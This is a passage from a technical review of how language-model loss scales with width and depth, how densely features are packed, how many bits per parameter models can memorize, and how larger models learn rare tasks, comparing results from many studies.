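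Shi and colleagues accept the measurements as support for an interpretation of the output matrix, but object that they "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) instead measures how much a model's responses overlap from input to output, because a dictionary of features at one layer does not describe how sensitive the whole network is.

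### Separating width from depth

Liu and colleagues also noted that wider models in all four families tend to have more layers, so a fit against width alone includes whatever depth contributes. They suggested that the loss due to size has one part that depends on width and another on depth. If designers balance width and depth well, both parts fall together, and an exponent near 1 could reflect either. Between about 70 and 700 billion parameters, they added, developers seem to have increased mostly depth, so a law based on width may be of little use for the largest models.

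A follow-up paper, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), fitted about 200 Chinchilla training runs with separate terms for width, depth and data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. This supports the 1/*m* law better than the original fit did, though the depth exponent is still uncertain.

The same study found that in Pythia-410M, the first and last layers changed a token's vector a lot, while the middle layers each turned it by a similar small angle. This held for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The researchers concluded that most layers do similar work and that averaging across them reduces error, as it does with repeated measurements.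 *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the study did not explain why the layers are similar.

The quantization model assumes that each skill uses a fixed number of parameters. If the averaging account is right, a deeper model instead uses more parameters for functions it already had. A common function's share of the parameters would then fall more slowly with model size than the quantization model predicts, and might not fall at all when a model gains only depth.

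Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the parts into one formula:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_1}{m} + \frac{c_2}{\ell} + \frac{c_3}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

Here τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the error that remains no matter how large the model is. They argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models and that the data affect only the coefficients $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. For a model with $N = 12m^2\ell$ parameters, the best shape keeps width proportional to depth, and limited width causes twice as much loss as limited depth. With that shape, the loss due to limited size falls as $N^{-1/3}$, close to the measured exponent of 0.35.

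The agreement doesn't rule out the quantization model, whose exponent can take that value if skill frequencies fall at the right rate. Liu and Gore also acknowledge that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to conclusively support the width and depth terms. The terms are harder to tell apart because loss changes little with the ratio of width to depth. In their Chinchilla fit, any ratio between about 20 and 180 gave a reducible loss within 5% of the best achievable.

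### Why the 1/m law leaves density open

None of these fits shows whether density rises or falls. If tokens are counted as features, density must fall as models widen, because the vocabulary stays the same size. The smallest Pythia model has about 98 tokens per dimension, and the largest has about 10. Untrained models with the same dimensions would show the same drop.

Models also represent features that are not tokens, such as whether a passage is legal text, and nobody knows how many more of these a larger model has. The overlap bound cannot help, because it barely depends on the number of directions once they greatly outnumber the dimensions:

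| Width | Directions | Directions per dimension | Smallest mean squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50,000 | 49 | 0.00096 |
| 4,096 | 50,000 | 12 | 0.00022 |
| 4,096 | 200,000 | 49 | 0.00024 |
| 4,096 | 800,000 | 195 | 0.00024 |

The squared overlap would shrink by a factor of about four between the narrow model and the wide one whether density fell to a quarter, stayed the same or quadrupled. An observed 1/*m* law for overlaps is therefore compatible with all three cases.

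Geometry does not usefully limit how densely features can be packed, because the number of recoverable features can grow exponentially with width when few are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this holds even for a linear decoder. The number of features active at once is a tighter constraint than the total. According to Shi and colleagues, the width that a single linear decoder needs grows almost with the square of the number active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total.

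Density also depends on what counts as represented. Shi and colleagues propose counting only features that a specified decoder can recover to a specified accuracy. If two rare features are stored in opposite directions along one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover both, which gives a density of two. The best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, so neither would count under a strict accuracy standard.

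### A toy model in which density rises and then falls

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks of many widths on 10,000 equally frequent and important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Training determined how many features each network represented. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped others, even though the features were statistically identical. The number represented grew with width until it reached all 10,000.

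Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of features per dimension rose with width at first and peaked around the width where the last features gained a direction. It then fell, because wider networks had more dimensions but no more features to represent.

The location of the peak depends on the cost of dropping a feature compared with the cost of keeping it. Let *n* be the total number of features and *E* the average number active at once. A dropped feature adds error in proportion to its frequency, *E*/*n*, whatever the width. A represented feature suffers interference from the others, and when all *n* are represented, that error is proportional to

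$$\frac{E^2}{nm}\log\frac{n}{E}$$

The two costs are comparable at a critical width of

$$m^* \sim E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

up to a constant factor. Below this width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features and depends only weakly on *m*. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and falls as 1/*m*. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more dimensions and the rarest were the last to gain a direction, which moved the transition to a larger width.

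The measured loss of language models falls roughly as 1/*m*, which suggests that they are above the critical width. If they are, and if the text fixes the number of features, widening a model lowers its feature density. But Guo and colleagues held the number of features constant, and a larger language model may learn distinctions that a smaller one does not.

The density at the transition then depends on how many of the new features are active together. With a constant factor of 1, the critical width for 10,000 features with 50 active is about 265, which gives a density of 38. If a model had a million features but still only 50 active at once, the critical width would rise to only about 495, and the density there would rise to about 2,000. If the number active also grew a hundredfold, to 5,000, the critical width would grow a hundredfold and the density would stay at 38. The toy model therefore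 predicts very different densities depending on whether finer features replace coarser ones on a given input or add to them.

### Estimates from inside the layers

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct estimate. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained them on three of the 24 layers of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. They counted the features active on more than one token in 100,000 and found 31,006 at layer 8, 28,665 at layer 12 and 29,169 at layer 16, or 28 to 30 per dimension. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries, which capped the count at 32 per dimension, and a larger dictionary might well have produced a higher count.

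Sarkar and Deka also estimated a critical width, using a formula with the same logarithm as Guo and colleagues' result. With about 220 to 250 features active at once, the estimate was between 1,065 and 1,186, slightly more than the model's actual width, which would make the model just too narrow to represent all its features well. However, their figures for layer 8 are inconsistent. They report 235 active features in the results but about 7,400 in the description of training. The higher figure would make the critical width about nine times as large.

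They then trained narrower copies of the model to imitate its predictions, keeping all 24 layers but varying the width from 128 to 1,024. The remaining error fell steadily with width, from 1.32 to 0.59. According to their theory, much of the error at width 128 comes from losing 88% of the original's features. Simple classifiers could still detect six broad properties, such as French or medical text, about as accurately in that copy as in the original. If the theory is right, the narrow copy lost mostly fine detail.

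This experiment does not test whether density changes with width, because the theory assumes that every copy can hold about 27 features per dimension, and Sarkar and Deka did not count the features in the copies. They also trained the copies on only about 490 million tokens, compared with 300 billion for the original. The widest copy has the same width and depth as the original and could in principle match it exactly, so its error of 0.59 probably reflects incomplete training more than a lack of room.

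Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a measure that gives less weight to rarely active features. They calculate each feature's fraction $p_i$ of the total activation in a layer and define the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

If 1,000 features are equally active, *F* is 1,000, but if a few of them account for most of the activation, *F* is much smaller. In one early MLP of Pythia-70M, 21,000 dictionary features were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600. With 512 dimensions, the density is 41 if every active feature is counted and 11 if the effective number is used. Elsewhere, the paper reports a peak of about 10,000 effective features for the same MLP, or 20 per dimension.

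Density also varied within the model. MLP outputs had the most effective features and attention outputs the fewest. The number rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again before the end. A single figure for the whole model would not show these differences, so a comparison between models has to match layers and components.

Bereska and colleagues advise comparing only networks analysed with identical settings. Their figures for Pythia-70M and Sarkar and Deka's for Pythia-410M come from studies that used different dictionaries, looked at different parts of the model and counted features differently. Density appears to rise or fall between the two sizes depending on which count is used for the smaller model.

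## How much a model can store, measured by training on synthetic data

Researchers can measure stored bits more easily than features if they generate the training data themselves, because they then know how much information the data contains. They can train models of different sizes on it and measure how much each one stores, usually in bits per parameter.

### Separating memorization from generalization

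A language model can also compress text. If it gives a passage probability *p*, a standard method called arithmetic coding can use its predictions to store the passage in about −log₂ *p* bits, known as the passage's code length. A passage with probability one in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and one that the model has memorized may take almost none.

However, a short code length does not prove memorization. A model might predict the end of "3, 6, 9, 12, 15" because that exact line was in its training data, or because it can count in threes. Morris and colleagues (*How much can language models memorize?*, 2026) therefore divide the information a model holds about its training data into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of arithmetic. Unintended memorization is information about the particular dataset that knowing the process would not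 provide.

To estimate the second part, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. For a passage *x*,

$$\text{memorized bits}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell(x)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the code length under the reference and $\ell$ is the code length under the trained model. If the reference needs 200 bits and the trained model needs 150, the model has memorized 50 bits about the passage. Adding up these values over the whole dataset gives the total.

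With ordinary text, the measured amount of memorization depends on how good the reference is. Random strings avoid this problem. If each of *T* tokens is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of *V*, no reference can encode the string in fewer than *T* log₂ *V* bits on average, and learning one string does not help predict any other. Any further compression must therefore come from memorization. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 704 bits. As a check, they tested their models on new random strings and measured less than 0.25 bits of apparent memorization per string.

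Experimenters measure a model's capacity by training it on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total number of bits it memorizes grows with the dataset and then levels off, and the highest total is its capacity.

Morris and colleagues found that this capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It was about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter when they trained in half precision, which uses 16 bits for each number, and 3.83 in full precision, which uses 32. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter thus increased capacity by less than 10%.

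These figures are lower bounds, because they measure what the models stored during training, which may be less than they could hold. Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time still added a few per cent.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of real text, unintended memorization peaked near the capacity they had measured with random strings, then fell as the models began to generalize. This may be because a model that can't store every passage reduces its error more by learning patterns that many passages share than by memorizing individual passages.

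### What counts as stored

Other studies report lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes 3.6 bits as a refinement of an earlier estimate of 2 bits, but the two numbers measure different things.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made the earlier estimate in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in ordinary sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in the names and attributes. The attributes were chosen at random and carry 47.6 bits per person. For a million people with names drawn from 160 million possibilities, each name adds about 7.3 bits. The dataset therefore contains about 55 million bits of knowledge, however many sentences express it. The models also had to learn grammar and the sentence templates, which may use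 parameters but add nothing to the count.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. They stored nearly everything if the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters would be enough for the million biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could use what they had stored to answer questions after further training, which a test on random strings does not show.

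In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured capacity in facts rather than bits, as the largest number of facts a model could learn while still recalling at least 95% of them exactly. When models were trained for a fixed number of passes through a table of real company records, capacity grew linearly with the number of non-embedding parameters. From a similar experiment on Wikidata, a public database, they estimated that memorizing its 15 billion facts in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact.

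Converting that into bits requires knowing how much information an average fact contains. At 30 bits per fact, the result would be 0.45 bits per parameter, but real facts are often partly predictable. A company's name may include its region, for example, which helps a model guess its longitude. Facts that repeat the same information can also take up extra room. Lu and colleagues found that learning the same facts in both directions, from company to legal representative and from representative to company, was about as hard as learning two unrelated sets.

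Requiring nearly complete recall also lowers the measured capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, on random strings. One adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 93% of the information in 1,600 strings, or 1.91 bits per trainable parameter. With 3,200 strings, it stored only 54% of the information but more in total, at 2.22 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues' method uses the higher figure, while a 95% recall threshold excludes it.

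In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. They also used a threshold, counting a string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. Capacity again grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models.

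The count includes all 100 bits of a memorized string and none from a string just below the accuracy threshold. If the errors were scattered at random, 90% accuracy would convey only about 53 of the 100 bits. But a model cannot predict a string's first few digits because it has not yet seen enough of the string to identify it, so some errors don't reflect poor storage. The threshold could therefore make the count too high or too low.

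### Which parameters to include

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported a result that appears to contradict all of these linear laws. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". For *N* facts, the smallest width was approximately

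$$d_{\min} = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

The width needed rose only from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts, so the number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width.

At 49,920 facts, the smallest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table. Dividing the information in the facts by that number gives about 152 bits per parameter. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, because a parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold 152 bits. Every entity had its own token, so the table gained a row for each new entity and eventually held 99% of all the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more, and the figure was levelling off.

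Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the entities from 9,216 to 144 and raised the relations from 1 to 64. The embedding table then had far fewer rows, and the width needed rose from 6 to about 46. Counting the table's parameters, the first model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8. A logarithmic law for width and a roughly linear law for total parameters can therefore describe the same models.

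Language models of different sizes usually have the same vocabulary, so a wider model has longer rows but no more of them. These experiments therefore do not imply that a model's storage would grow exponentially with width.

### How often the model sees each item

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Each appearance of a fact in training counts as an exposure, whatever the wording, so one pass through a large corpus may include thousands of exposures to a common fact and only one to a rare fact.

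Lu and colleagues found the same dependence on repetition. The number of facts a model could learn rose quickly with more passes over the data and levelled off after about 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorized hardly any facts accurately.

Repetition probably explains much of the low figure from Nguyen and colleagues. They made each string's frequency proportional to 1/rank to roughly imitate natural data. Over the full training run of a 12-layer model, the most frequent string would appear about 4 million times and the rarest only about 42 times. Each model memorized strings roughly in order of frequency, so the limit it reached depended partly on how often it had seen the rarer strings.

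The number of exposures needed to memorize a string also varies. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorized a random string after fewer exposures, even though such strings contain no patterns for a better model to exploit. Within each 12-layer model, strings that appeared one-tenth as often needed about one-fifth as many exposures. The models memorized the rarer strings later in training, which suggests that models become more efficient at memorizing with practice.

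To test this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some strings after a single presentation. They call this meta-memorization.

An experiment with a pretrained model also suggests that 1,000 exposures are not always necessary. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data for an adapter. After 12 exposures, the adapter had stored an average of 18.9 bits of each identifier. But it had plenty of spare capacity, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can store a few items and doesn't measure how much it can hold in total.

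### Data and training settings

Other training data can greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as many tokens of "junk" text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when it saw each fact 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. The token let the model learn which passages to prioritize, so a fixed storage limit does not explain most of the loss.

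Measured capacity also depends on training settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used random data and the same basic method as Morris and colleagues, but found only 0.78 bits per parameter. It measured the storage of a single label after each short input, and it trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Both techniques are designed to discourage memorizing individual examples, but the study did not test how much of the difference they explain.

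Basareh and colleagues showed that scaling depends heavily on tuning. When they adjusted only the learning rate and the number of examples in each step, the parameters needed outside the embedding grew roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of facts. When they also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate fell during training, they found the logarithmic law for width. They argue that earlier studies found worse scaling because they trained and tuned their models too little. That may be true for the parameters outside the embedding, but when all parameters are counted, their figure is close to that of Allen-Zhu and Li, even though they allowed up to 40 times as many exposures.

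| Study | What the model learned | What counted as stored | Repetition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | Reduction in code length | A million training steps | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Information in names and attributes | 1,000 exposures | 2–2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Information in names and attributes | 100 exposures | About 1 |
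| Lu and colleagues | Company records and Wikidata | Number of facts, with 95% recall | 100 passes for the Wikidata estimate | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | Whole strings, at 90% accuracy | From about 42 to 4 million presentations | 0.5–1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Complete datasets, with 100% recall | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0–2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | Reduction in the labels' code length | Up to 5,000 passes | 0.78 |

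The figures don't converge over time, as they would if each study were refining the same constant. They also vary within individual studies when only the amount of training changes. Most of the studies agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameters when the data, training and definition of capacity stay the same, so a larger model can store more in total but about the same number of bits per parameter.

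### Where the memories are

Nguyen and colleagues also investigated which parts of a model hold the memorized strings. They trained one-layer models on one set of random strings and then on a second set. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. They saved the weights just before the switch and again at the end, then combined the old MLP weights with the new attention weights and tested this hybrid on the first set without further training.

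The hybrid predicted the first set better than chance. The old MLP weights therefore still held information about particular strings, and the new attention weights could provide the input needed to retrieve some of it. This suggests attention learns a reusable way of identifying a string from its opening digits, while the MLP stores what comes next.

Other measurements support this division. Nguyen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell apart 1,000 strings the model had never seen. Classifiers using the attention output were more than 80% accurate from early in training, while the accuracy of those using the MLP output stayed well below 50% and later declined. Individual attention heads also tended to read from fixed positions, whichever string they were processing. This could explain meta-memorization, because a model that can already identify strings well only needs to store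 their contents.

Attention weights, like MLPs, can evidently store facts, but they seem to need more repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP from some of their models and still measured about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs reduced bits per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained adapters of nearly equal size on different parts of a small model. Adapters on MLPs stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for those on attention. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter, although they suggest that better training settings for the attention adapter might narrow the gap.

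In the common transformer design, MLPs have two thirds of each layer's parameters at any width. If MLPs and attention each store a constant number of bits per parameter, their shares of the stored information also stay constant as the model grows.

### Data relative to capacity

Whether a larger model memorizes a larger share depends on how much data it has to learn. Let *K* be the information in a random dataset, in bits, and let *c* be the number of bits a model can store per parameter. For a model with *N* parameters, the data-to-capacity ratio is

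$$r = \frac{K}{cN}$$

Let *r* be the amount of information in the dataset divided by the model's capacity. If *r* is below 1, an ideally trained model can store the whole dataset using a fraction *r* of its capacity. If *r* is above 1, it fills its capacity but stores only a fraction 1/*r* of the data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 360 million bits, a tenth of a dataset of 3.6 billion bits. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much random data, would memorize ten times as much, but it would still fill its capacity and store a tenth of the data.

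The ratio also affects the speed of memorization. For random labels and values of *r* between about 0.02 and 0.5, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that the number of passes needed was about

$$12\,e^{11.1r}$$

By this formula, a model would need about 37 passes to learn a dataset that takes up a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to learn one that takes up half. A larger model would therefore memorize the same dataset in fewer passes, but it would need just as many if the dataset grew in proportion to its capacity.

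Language models train on far more text than they could store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this is about 0.0019 bits per token. The largest Pythia model has 1.5 times as many parameters but trained on only about 300 billion tokens. At the same number of bits per parameter, it can hold about 0.14 bits per token, 75 times as much.

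Within the Pythia family, capacity per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. It would have stayed constant if the developers had increased the number of tokens at the same rate as the number of parameters.

Dividing a model's capacity by the number of training tokens gives only an average. A model could use thousands of bits to store a software licence that appears throughout its training data and almost none to store most other pages. Researchers can therefore extract long passages from a released model even if its average is low.

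### From random strings to natural text

A model's capacity is the most it could memorize in a particular experiment, and ordinary training may use very little of it. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held more than 4 million bits. They subtracted the result for similar adapters trained on other additions and found that it had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples. The original model could already solve most of the problems, and learning to solve the rest required little memorization.

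Random strings contain no rules, so they cannot show how a model divides its capacity between learning rules and memorizing examples. Lu and colleagues found some evidence that the two compete. When they trained a model on facts together with sentiment classification or logical inference between sentences, it recalled fewer facts than a model trained on the facts alone. They did not measure how much capacity the added tasks used.

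Dividing the bits that generalization saves in code length by the model's capacity would not give the share of capacity that generalization uses. A model that can count in threes saves bits on every such sequence, so the total saving grows with the amount of text even though the rule takes up the same space in the parameters. The bits saved on memorized random strings are a lower bound on the information stored in the parameters, but the bits saved by general rules are not.

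With natural text, the boundary between memorization and generalization also depends on the reference model. If the reference model already predicts that Paris is the capital of France, little or none of that fact counts as memorization in the trained model, even if the trained model learned it by repetition. With a weaker reference model, the same fact would count as memorized. Unintended memorization is therefore different from factual knowledge, and a fall in it does not show that a model uses less of its capacity for facts.

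Another limit is that the largest models in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and many had only a few million. Nguyen and colleagues propose using artificial data with controlled amounts of structure, so that models can both memorize examples and learn reusable patterns. Researchers could then vary model size and see whether memorization or pattern learning benefits more from the extra capacity.

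## What larger models learn with the extra room, tested by controlled training

To test whether larger models use their extra capacity to learn rules or to memorize examples, researchers need data that a model could fit either way, unlike random strings, which it can only memorize. They typically train models on part of a rule-based task, such as half of all sums of two numbers, and test them on the other half. A model that has only memorized the training sums gets those right and the rest wrong.

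These experiments have produced conflicting results. In some, only the larger models learn the rule, and in others, only the smallest does.

### Which features a model of a given width keeps

The scaling-law formula suggests that a small model can't learn to make some predictions. Unlimited data would remove the error due to limited data but not the error due to limited size, so a larger model would keep an advantage however long both trained. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigates what the smaller model fails to learn.

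They started with a linear network that learns many regression tasks at once. Task *k* makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training examples, and its answers depend on a list of features. The strength of feature *j*, written $\lambda_{k,j}$, is the error on that task if the network lacks the feature. No two tasks have a feature in common. All of them share a layer of width *m*, which can hold only *m* features because the network is linear. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task:

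$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Huang and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest loss keeps the *m* features with the highest utility and drops the rest.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and in both tasks the strength of feature *j* is 1/*j*². The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. Four of the common task's features have higher utilities (0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06), so a network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task.

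| Width | Features for the common task | Features for the rare task | Rare task's share of the width | Error left on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 15% | 17% |
| Very large | – | – | About 19% | Near 0% |

The limit follows from the utilities. If the network keeps every feature with a utility above *t*, it keeps about $\sqrt{0.95/t}$ features for the common task and $\sqrt{0.05/t}$ for the rare one. Their ratio is √19, about 4.4 to 1, for any *t*.

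The rare task's share jumps when its first feature fits, varies between 11% and 20%, and then settles at about 19%. The width it uses grows throughout. The common task also gains features, from 4 to 17 in the table, while its share drops from 100% to 85%.

This differs from the quantization model, in which a common skill uses a fixed number of parameters and its share shrinks towards zero. Here, each task has an endless supply of weaker features, so even the common task can always use more room. The share each task approaches as the model grows depends on how quickly the strengths fall. If each feature had half the strength of the one before, the common task would have only four or five more features than the rare task, and the rare task's share would approach 50%. If strengths fell almost as slowly as 1/*j*, the rare task's share would be close to 5%, the same as its frequency.

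### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

A network with room for a rare task still has to learn it from occasional examples, and updates for common tasks can undo what it learns in between. The simplest case is a single neuron that two tasks compete for. Let θ be the small angle between the neuron's direction and the one that suits the common task. An example of the rare task increases θ, and every example of the common task then reduces it. After *G* common examples,

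$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

where η is the size of each training step. If η is 0.01, about 14% of the rare task's effect remains after 100 common examples and 2% after 200. With two neurons, each task can have its own.

In a wider network, the common tasks interfere less once the network fits them well. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of their combined gradient is at most

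$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

where δ is the frequency-weighted error left on the common tasks and $\mu_1$ is the highest utility among their features. As the error approaches zero, so does the gradient, and the common tasks stop changing the weights.

The rare feature can displace a common one only if it also has a higher utility than the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep. In the example above, the fourth common feature has a utility of 0.059, which is higher than the rare task's 0.05. The fifth has a utility of 0.038, so the rare task gets its first feature at width 5.

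To test retention, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 32 tasks but withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time. They then supplied its missing examples in a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, whereas wide networks kept enough to build on. In a separate test, ten times as much training did not help narrow networks learn the tasks they had no room for.

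### Rare tasks in language-model training

Huang and colleagues then inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary text and trained OLMo models on up to 210 billion tokens of the mixture. The models had nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, with widths from 64 to 4,096.

Both tasks used 100 random tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example gave two of these tokens, followed by a third that indicated whether the first had the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" meant that "address" had a lower value than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token's value was the sum of the first two values, starting again from 0 after 99. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. Because the values were hidden and arbitrary, a model could answer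 the other half only by working out the order of the tokens or the rule for adding them.

The experimenters varied how often task examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and they answered both the training pairs and the held-out pairs correctly. Modular addition sometimes produced grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it begins to answer new ones correctly. This happened only in larger models that were trained on the task often.

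The effect of model size depended on how often the comparison examples appeared. With about 10 to 100 per batch, models of all sizes had nearly the same task loss at any given loss on ordinary text, though larger models got to that point with less data. With one per batch, the smaller models fell behind one by one, and their task loss levelled off. For the same total number of examples, inserting 100 every 100 batches led to a higher task loss than inserting one in every batch.

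The larger models also represented more of what the tasks required. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along that direction with another token's, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time. For modular addition, they counted Fourier modes, wave-like patterns over the numbers 0 to 99 that networks can use to add, and found more of them in larger models. But the count covered all layers, and the smallest model had 8 while the others had 16, so its low count may partly reflect having fewer layers.

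These measurements show which tasks a model has learned, but not what share of its capacity each task uses. If one direction is enough to represent token order at every size, token order takes up 0.05% of the width of the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.02% of the 4-billion-parameter model. That share would rise from zero at the size where a model first learns the task, then fall in wider models.

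To look for interference, the researchers examined the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. They measured the cosine similarity between the direction that would most reduce the task's loss and the gradient from ordinary text. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore pushed the small model's task neurons erratically along the task direction and had almost no consistent effect on the large model's.

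This fits the theory, but it doesn't test the theorem about common tasks. The theorem concerns the size of their gradient, but cosine similarity ignores size. Some of the drop follows from width alone, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in more dimensions. The larger model is about 11 times as wide, which would reduce the typical similarity of random gradients by a factor of 3.3 if the number of neurons were the same. Extra room could therefore reduce interference even if the model fitted ordinary text no better.

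Too little training seems unlikely to explain why the small models failed, since the smallest was trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter. But Huang and colleagues did not test whether much longer training would help, and they consider their explanation compatible with others, such as that larger models learn more from each example.

### Sudden gains in factual knowledge

Competition with ordinary text also affects how models learn facts, which they can't work out from a general rule. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained Pythia models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. With the proportion of biographies fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the facts, while those somewhat above it recalled more than 60%. This threshold size was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture.

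The small models had enough room to store the biographies, which would contain about 15 million bits apart from the names, judging by Allen-Zhu and Li's similar dataset. A 70-million-parameter model can hold far more than that when it trains on nothing else. But when biographies made up 20% of the data, a model of that size recalled almost nothing, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump with the principle behind the rule for dividing a layer's width, that capacity should go wherever it reduces the loss most. In a small model, that is web text, which still has many common patterns to learn. As the model grows, extra capacity helps less with web text, until using it for the biographies would reduce the loss more. Because all the biographies are equally valuable, the model then switches to learning most of them at once. The utility rule produces the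 same kind of jump when a rare task gets its first feature.

The pattern was similar for a mathematical skill, calculating the slope between two points. Larger models in this set-up therefore learned both facts and a procedure, depending on what the data contained and how often it appeared.

### Experiments in which small models generalized better

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) found instead that the smallest model they tested generalized best. They trained character-level models on addition and subtraction with the numbers 0 to 9, withholding the four problems that combined 5 and 7. A model with 1,460 parameters solved all four on each of ten attempts. Models with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters never did, although they solved every problem they had trained on. On a separate list of 50 capital cities, the smallest model recalled only 8%, while the larger models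 recalled them all.

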